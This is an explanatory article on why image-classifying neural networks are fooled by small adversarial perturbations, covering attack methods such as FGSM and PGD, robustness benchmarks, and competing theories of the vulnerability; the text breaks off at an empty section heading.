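# Why neural networks are sensitive to structured high-frequency noise, and whether training can make them ignore it

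## What these perturbations are and how they are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer without changing what a person would consider the right one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Most research on these perturbations concerns networks that recognise images. A person comparing the original and altered images usually sees faint grain or no difference, but the network may give the altered image an unrelated label, often with high confidence. Researchers disagree about why networks are sensitive to these perturbations, and have had only partial success in training networks to ignore them.

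### Discovery

Spammers were already evading learned filters in 2004, but as late as 2013 many researchers still hoped that more complex, non-linear models would resist such tricks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks did not. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. On AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories, they altered pictures of different things until the network labelled them all "ostrich", although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

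A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this slow search with a single calculation. The demonstration used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, and moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This changed GoogLeNet's label for the photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The picture became the field's usual illustration, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

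### Images, scores and gradients

A neural network receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes such as aeroplane and cat, measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. If x is the list for an image, a perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ.

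The network computes one score for each class from x, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p shrinks.

Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, that gradient is 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the attacker's calculation takes about as much computation as one training step on that image.

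### Norms and budgets

The literature mostly uses two norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary geometric length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that an attacker may use.

The most common limit on a perturbation for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means each colour value may change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. If all 3,072 values in an image change by the full amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual limit for ImageNet is only 4/255, but images at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 length can reach about 6.1.

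An ℓ2 budget allows different changes from an ℓ∞ budget. The standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who spreads it evenly can change each value by a little over two brightness steps. The attacker can also use it all on a single value and move that value by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids.

Both norms are imperfect substitutes for a criterion that is harder to define, whether a person would still give the same answer. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 change that nobody would notice. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) defend the usual budgets because the true label should stay the same everywhere within them, but accept that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

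### Spatial frequency

Norms measure how large a pattern is, and spatial frequency describes how fine it is. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a set of parallel light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. For one colour channel of an N by N image the formula is

X(u, v) = Σₐ Σ_b x(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

where a and b are the pixel's coordinates, and X(u, v) gives the strength and position of the wave that completes u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. The finest stripes a 32-pixel row can hold alternate light and dark from one pixel to the next, at 16 cycles per image. Adding all the waves together again restores the picture exactly.

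Filtering means deleting some waves before adding up the rest. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and leaves a blurred picture with its broad shapes and colours. A high-pass filter keeps the fast waves and leaves thin outlines and texture on a flat grey background. The transform also conserves energy, meaning that the squared ℓ2 norm of a perturbation equals the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, up to a constant factor. This makes it possible to calculate exactly what share of a perturbation's energy lies at high frequency. The definition of an adversarial perturbation doesn't fix that share, because coarse and fine stripes of the same strength count equally toward an ℓ2 budget.

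People hardly see faint fine detail because the eye's optics blur the finest stripes and its light-sensitive cells are too widely spaced to record anything finer still. Sensitivity to contrast is greatest at a few cycles per degree of the visual field and vanishes at roughly 50 to 60. JPEG compression relies on this when it stores fine detail coarsely. Busy texture in a photograph also helps to hide a faint pattern. However, a pattern with a fixed number of cycles per image has fewer cycles per degree when the image is enlarged or viewed from closer up. If someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture until it fills a screen, its highest frequencies become thick, easily visible stripes.

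### Kinds of noise

Several patterns that look alike to a person differ in how somebody makes them and in what that person must know about the network.

| Pattern | How to make it | Same for every image? | Knowledge of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | Draw each value separately by chance | No | None |
| Perturbation for one image | Follow the gradient of the loss for that image | No | Its weights, or a substitute network |
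| Universal pattern | Search for one perturbation that works on many images | Yes | Its weights, or a substitute network |
| Single-frequency wave | Choose one direction, spacing and strength | Yes | None, or its answers, to choose the worst wave |
| Procedural texture | Run a short graphics formula of the sort that draws artificial clouds or wood grain | Yes | None, or its answers, to adjust a few settings |

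Structured noise here means noise with regularities that a network responds to, which includes everything in the table except the random noise. Random noise spreads its energy evenly, on average, over all the waves that fit on a pixel grid. Most of these waves are fairly fine (on a 32 by 32 grid, about four fifths of them exceed 8 cycles per image), so random noise has a lot of high-frequency content despite lacking structure.

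Random noise affects networks far less than perturbations computed to cause errors. In an early comparison on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that made a small network misread every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as large, made the digits barely legible but still left 51% of the answers correct.

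Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations more closely. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found the smallest adversarial perturbation that worked on each test image they could attack, about 90% of the total. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of those images. When the random perturbations were up to twice the ℓ2 length of the adversarial one, at least one changed the network's answer on 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.57% at five times the length and about 41% at ten times. Two pretrained ImageNet networks were less sensitive to random perturbations, with 2.5% and 1.4% at ten times the length, although adversarial perturbations succeeded on more than 94% of their images.

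The result varies with the data. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, random noise five times as long as the adversarial perturbation caused an error on 13% of the vulnerable images. Even so, an engineer who tested these networks only with moderate random noise would conclude that they were stable. Random noise rarely causes errors because, in thousands of dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with a harmful one.

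### Computing a perturbation

The calculation behind the panda picture, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function discards the size of each entry and keeps its sign, so every colour value moves by exactly ε, up where that raises the loss and down elsewhere. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

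One large step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget, and in a deep network it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each colour value to the allowed range. If the budget is eight brightness levels, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and attackers often repeat it from several such points.

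Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the field's standard attack and also trained networks on the perturbations it finds. Their tests of one such CIFAR-10 network show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack used. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

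An attacker does not always need the target's weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one network often changes the answer of another, even when the two differ in design or were trained on separate sets of images. This effect is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the networks tend to make the same mistake. They computed perturbations on a deep network for MNIST and tested the perturbed images on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This agreement is hard to explain if each network has its own random blind spots.

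Transferred perturbations are usually weaker than direct ones. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step perturbations on an independently trained copy of their network, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training barely affected the original, which was still 86.0% accurate.

### Robust accuracy and hidden gradients

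Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower but never raise. Other methods prove a lower bound, but they often understate a network's robustness by a wide margin.

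An upper bound misleads most when the attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without removing the harmful perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Some defences insert an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. Others randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Others run the image through a long chain of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

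Attackers can counter each of these. If a defence cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker runs the cleaning step as normal but computes the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged, which works because the cleaned image is close to the original. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If it uses a long chain of computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables whose gradient does not vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018, which were all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly.

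They also listed five warning signs, which are results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. For example, a one-step attack should not beat PGD, and an attack with an unlimited budget should never fail. Many later papers treated passing these checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear strong only because its gradients are obfuscated.

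### AutoAttack and the public leaderboard

PGD can fail even without an unusual defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the failures to PGD's fixed step size and some to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. They divided all the scores of one such network, a published CIFAR-10 defence, by a constant. This changed none of the network's decisions, but PGD then found many perturbations that it had missed.

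Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method with a different loss, built from ratios of score differences, which multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot affect;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation able to change the answer;
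- a random search that uses only the network's scores and needs no gradient at all.

AutoAttack has no parameters for the user to set, which removes a common cause of accidentally weak tests. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack remains the standard tool, though researchers have begun to grade the attacks as well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which scores each attack by how close it comes, across many perturbation budgets, to the best result that any combination of attacks has achieved.

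RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, give random answers, or solve an optimisation problem for every image, because no standard test handles those reliably. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on it: 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 38 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. On the main CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, while the leading entry scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the leader scores 75.22% and 42.66%.

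The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and these show where AutoAttack overestimates robustness. One entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used perturbations transferred from the network it was based on. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, which is its AutoAttack score. That model is the leading network plus an extra step that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. When testers attacked it using a substitute gradient for the extra step, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, RobustBench recorded 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without the step.

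## The view that many tiny changes add up in high dimensions

An early and still influential explanation of adversarial perturbations is that many tiny changes add up. Changing one colour value in a photograph by a few brightness steps has almost no effect on a network's scores, but an image contains thousands of these values, and the effects accumulate when they all push the scores in the same direction. Some researchers go further and argue that any classifier with very many inputs must be vulnerable to these perturbations. The arithmetic of adding up small effects is sound, but whether every such classifier must be vulnerable depends heavily on how the data are distributed.

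### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each value in an image x by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. It chooses between two answers based on whether the score exceeds a threshold. Adding a perturbation δ to any image changes the score by w·δ.

Suppose no input value may change by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δ = ε·sign(w). Each value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random sign noise also changes every value by ε, but in a random direction. About half the contributions are positive and half negative, so most cancel. The shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε√(Σ wᵢ²), or ε‖w‖₂.

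Random sign noise and the aligned pattern are equally large by any norm, but the aligned pattern typically shifts the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much. If the d weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation s, their average absolute size is s√(2/π). Then ‖w‖₁ is about ds√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is about s√d, so the ratio is about √(2d/π). This is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 310 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, random sign noise typically shifts the score by 1.7s, while the aligned pattern shifts it by 77s. The ratio would reach √d if all the weights had the same size, and would fall to about 1 if one weight were much larger than all the others combined.

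The same calculation explains why the most harmful pattern can look like noise. Each entry of sign(w) depends on only one weight, and neighbouring weights need not have the same sign. If their signs are unrelated, the pattern flips between lighter and darker from pixel to pixel like a series of coin tosses, and an observer who doesn't know w can't distinguish it from random noise. If neighbouring weights have the same sign, the pattern forms broad patches that a person can see.

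### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Many deep networks consist of linear pieces, though they are not linear overall. The most common processing unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the change in the network's scores is exactly proportional to the change in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers favour such units because they are easy to train, and that the same property makes networks easy to perturb.

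They supported this with experiments on MNIST digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error was wrong 99% of the time when every pixel moved by a quarter of the brightness range along sign(w). A deep piecewise linear network that classified all ten digits misread 89.4% of images under a one-step attack of the same size. Its scores changed almost linearly along the attack direction, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of perturbation sizes. This suggests that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, which would help explain transfer, since networks that learn similar weights share harmful directions. Training on random noise of the same size left error rates under attack at 86% to 90%, as expected from the linear argument.

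*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption that an image and its perturbed version lie on the same linear piece of the network. They did not, and the network was less linear along the path to the perturbed image than along a path in a random direction. This refutes the strictest form of the argument. A looser form could still hold, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and a one-step attack would be unlikely to succeed so often if the slopes changed completely along the way.

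### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a more serious objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The shift w·δ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. A larger image therefore gives the attacker more values to change but also a larger score to overcome.

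One test of this view enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50. A linear classifier had 2.7% error at both sizes. Making it misread 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is a typical change of about 0.16 of the brightness range per pixel in both cases. The extra dimensions therefore didn't help the attacker, but they did widen the gap between the worst pattern and random noise. This suggests that high dimension is a better explanation for why random noise does so little harm than for why the worst perturbation is so small.

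Linearity is not sufficient to produce adversarial perturbations either. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The most efficient way to change its prediction is to turn the right half from black to white, which also changes the correct label, so this classifier has no adversarial perturbations.

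In their view, a classifier is fragile when its boundary runs close to the data, which can happen because real images hardly vary in some directions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, for instance, so a fine checkerboard pattern contributes little to most photographs. A classifier can put a large weight on such a direction with almost no effect on its outputs for ordinary images. An attacker can then change the output substantially by moving an image slightly along that direction.

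For a linear classifier, the effect has an exact form. Let b be the direction from one class average to the other, and z a direction at right angles to b in which the images barely vary. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ gives the weight vector

c = cos θ · b + sin θ · z

A class average that was a distance D from the untilted boundary is now only D cos θ away. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v_b along b and v_z along z, the share of images that change sides as the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

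(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v_b) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_b) · tan θ₁)]

With variances of 1 and one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer on only 0.2% of images, so test accuracy would barely change. But the tilt shrinks the distance from a class average to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

Tanay and Griffin produced this tilt by weakening regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. With a strong penalty, the tilt was about 4 degrees. The weights for separating 3s from 7s in MNIST looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the perturbations were smooth and easily visible. With a very weak penalty, the classifier overfitted, meaning that it fitted accidental features of its training images, and the tilt reached about 83 degrees. Its weights then looked like high-frequency noise, much like the perturbations that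 fool deep networks on ImageNet.

They suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but did not demonstrate it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. This account has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that overfit separate training sets should tilt in different ways. Their shared mistakes suggest that they respond to regularities in the data.

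### When errors must lie close to every image

A stronger version of the dimensional argument needs no assumption about the classifier. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a typical size of 1/√n, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator, an effect called concentration of measure. If the classifier's errors form a cap that covers 1% of the surface, the cap extends to within about 2.3/√n of the equator, and a typical point is a short distance from it. A cap is the most compact shape, so errors that covered the same area in any other shape would be even closer to a typical point.

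*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to an artificial task. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, restricted to moves along the sphere, found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

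They proved that a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Three network designs came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. So on this task, networks can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

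The same experiments show that high dimension does not make errors inevitable. A network with squared units, which suit the shape of the spheres, reached a perfect solution when given unlimited training data. With a million training points it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong and adversarial perturbations could fool it again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres robustly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the sphere result is a warning about geometry and does not prove that robustness on real images is impossible.

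For real images, the limit is much looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with this accuracy to be about five times as robust.

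Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a limit for images whose values run from 0 to 1, which occupy a cube with one dimension per value. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns no more than half the cube to that class, a random image from it is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

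1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

A class spread evenly over half the cube has U = 2. At least 99.94% of its images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a misclassified image. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, this distance is fewer than five brightness steps per value. But photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, so U can be too large for the formula to guarantee anything. The formula also applies to an ℓ∞ budget, but at 8/255 it guarantees nothing even for the evenly spread class.

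Shafahi and colleagues then separated the effect of dimension from the effect of the kind of data. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, unchanged. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, which suggests a weakness in training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, even though its dimension is slightly lower, and Shafahi and colleagues attributed most of the difference to its more varied images.

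Limits of this kind apply fully to some networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations at any fixed depth and any width. A network can therefore be fragile before any training, although the proof does not cover trained weights. The existence of a nearby error also does not guarantee that an attacker can find it, and Huang (2026) builds a general theory on this distinction in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*.

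### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided assumptions about the distribution of photographs by studying the noise around a single image. If the boundary is flat, the error rate μ in Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ fixes the distance d to the nearest error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54. If a network misclassifies 1% of such noisy copies, the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.23, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and it was close for most images. Adversarial training produced the largest departure, with the nearest errors somewhat further away than predicted.

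This makes the small size of adversarial perturbations much less surprising. A network that occasionally fails in heavy noise should have errors about as close as those that attackers find, even if its decision boundary has no strange pockets. Robustness also requires a very low error rate in this noise. If the boundary is flat, the rate must be below about 3 in 10 million for the nearest error to lie beyond 0.5, the standard ℓ2 limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10. The formula does not explain why networks fail in noise where people can still recognize the images.

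### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer the most recent version of the dimensional view. They argue that the important dimension belongs to the set of images that a network confidently places in a class, and that this can change with training even though the number of inputs is fixed. They call the set a perceptual manifold and define it, for a class c and images with D values between 0 and 1, as

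PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise log p(c | x). After each step they clip every value back to the range from 0 to 1, and they stop once the probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

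d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if the variation is equal in all of them. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so we can estimate d from the observed ratios. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

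| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | About 250 | At least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | About 20 | Not estimated |
| Standard ImageNet network | Over 130,000 of 150,528 | Not estimated |

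Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a standard network confidently accepts exponentially many images as cats that no person would. They argue that such a large set must pass close to every other image, and illustrate this with an ellipsoid. If a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid has a random centre in the cube, its expected squared distance from a random point is about

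(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of its radii. Two random points in the cube differ by an average of 1/6 in squared distance per dimension. The ellipsoid can't reach into the D − d directions outside its own, so each of those contributes the full 1/6. Within its own directions, only the distance beyond its radius counts. For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller figure means a length of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that an 8/255 budget allows on CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid illustrates the direction of the effect but doesn't account for its size.

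In tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, which also lay further from random starting images. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most samples looked like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable. Those classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, which is still about ten times the figure for photographs.

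Salvatore and colleagues found a similar result in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They sampled images whose match with a caption scored at least 0.6, whereas real photographs typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio exceeded 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. The manifold for a control caption of random letters had practically the same dimension, so the high dimension has little to do with the caption's meaning. It shows how easily an optimiser can steer noise towards any target in CLIP.

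In the strict mathematical sense, every network's manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any member leaves its probability above 0.9. The dimension figures are participation ratios, which measure how evenly the samples spread, and the samples begin as noise. A million images of uniform noise would also have a ratio of about 3,060. If a slight change makes a network confident, its samples keep the spread of the original noise, whereas a robust network requires larger changes that reshape the image. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same fact, which is that a small change to almost any noise image can make a standard network confidently assign it to any class.

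### Dimension as a cause

Human vision is hard to reconcile with the claim that a large number of inputs makes fragility unavoidable. The eye has millions of light-sensitive cells, far more than the number of values in a typical ImageNet input, yet people correctly classify images that networks misclassify. The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to any classifier, so they would apply to a person too if photographs filled the space as evenly as the theorems require. This objection does not apply to the explanation based on the dimension of the perceptual manifold, because that dimension depends on what the network has learned.

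The evidence for that version is a correlation between robustness and a lower-dimensional manifold, and either could cause the other. Adversarial training teaches a network not to change its answer under small perturbations. This alone would make it harder to alter noise until the network confidently classifies it as a cat, so the lower dimension could be a result of robustness. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension.

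Testing the causal claim requires changing the geometry directly. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained small networks one layer at a time, controlling how far apart each layer placed images of different classes relative to images of the same class. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy more slowly than an ordinary network as a one-step attack grew stronger. This suggests that geometry can affect robustness, but the method controls distances inside the network, not the dimension of the manifold in image space. A more decisive experiment would reduce that dimension without training on adversarial perturbations, then measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

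## The view that networks read real but faint signals in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often contain information about real images, which they should not if the errors near an image are only accidents of geometry. They attributed the vulnerability to a network's "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", meaning patterns that also predict the labels of new images. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a network learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. For a cat, these patterns can include faint regularities in the pixels as well as the ears. An adversarial perturbation leaves the ears alone and replaces the faint evidence for "cat" with faint evidence for something else.

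### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ > 0

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and their labels. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some γ > 0

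E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is negative, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training uses a loss that depends only on how useful a feature is, so it does not penalize a network for relying on non-robust features.

### One reliable feature and many faint ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a toy problem in which the most accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

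With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single faint input has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, so it is nearly useless by itself. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 can move the average of the faint inputs from 0.03y to −0.03y, which cuts the first classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same change can't reverse the sign of x₁, so the second classifier's accuracy stays at 95%.

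A cleverer combination of the inputs doesn't escape the problem. Suppose the true label is +1, x₁ is also +1, and the attacker has made the faint inputs look like those of class −1. The result looks exactly like an unaltered example of class −1 in which x₁ happens to be wrong. A very accurate classifier must answer −1 for such examples, so it gets the attacked one wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples is at most τ, its robust accuracy is at most

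p · τ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19τ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

The faint inputs add up in the same way as the tiny changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, but the toy problem also shows that the classifier has the weights an attacker exploits because they make it more accurate. The problem is deliberately harsh, since no classifier for it can be both robust and very accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial problem where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

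Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly related to the label. When they used only the more predictive pixels, the classifier was robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but made it less robust.

### Removing the non-robust features

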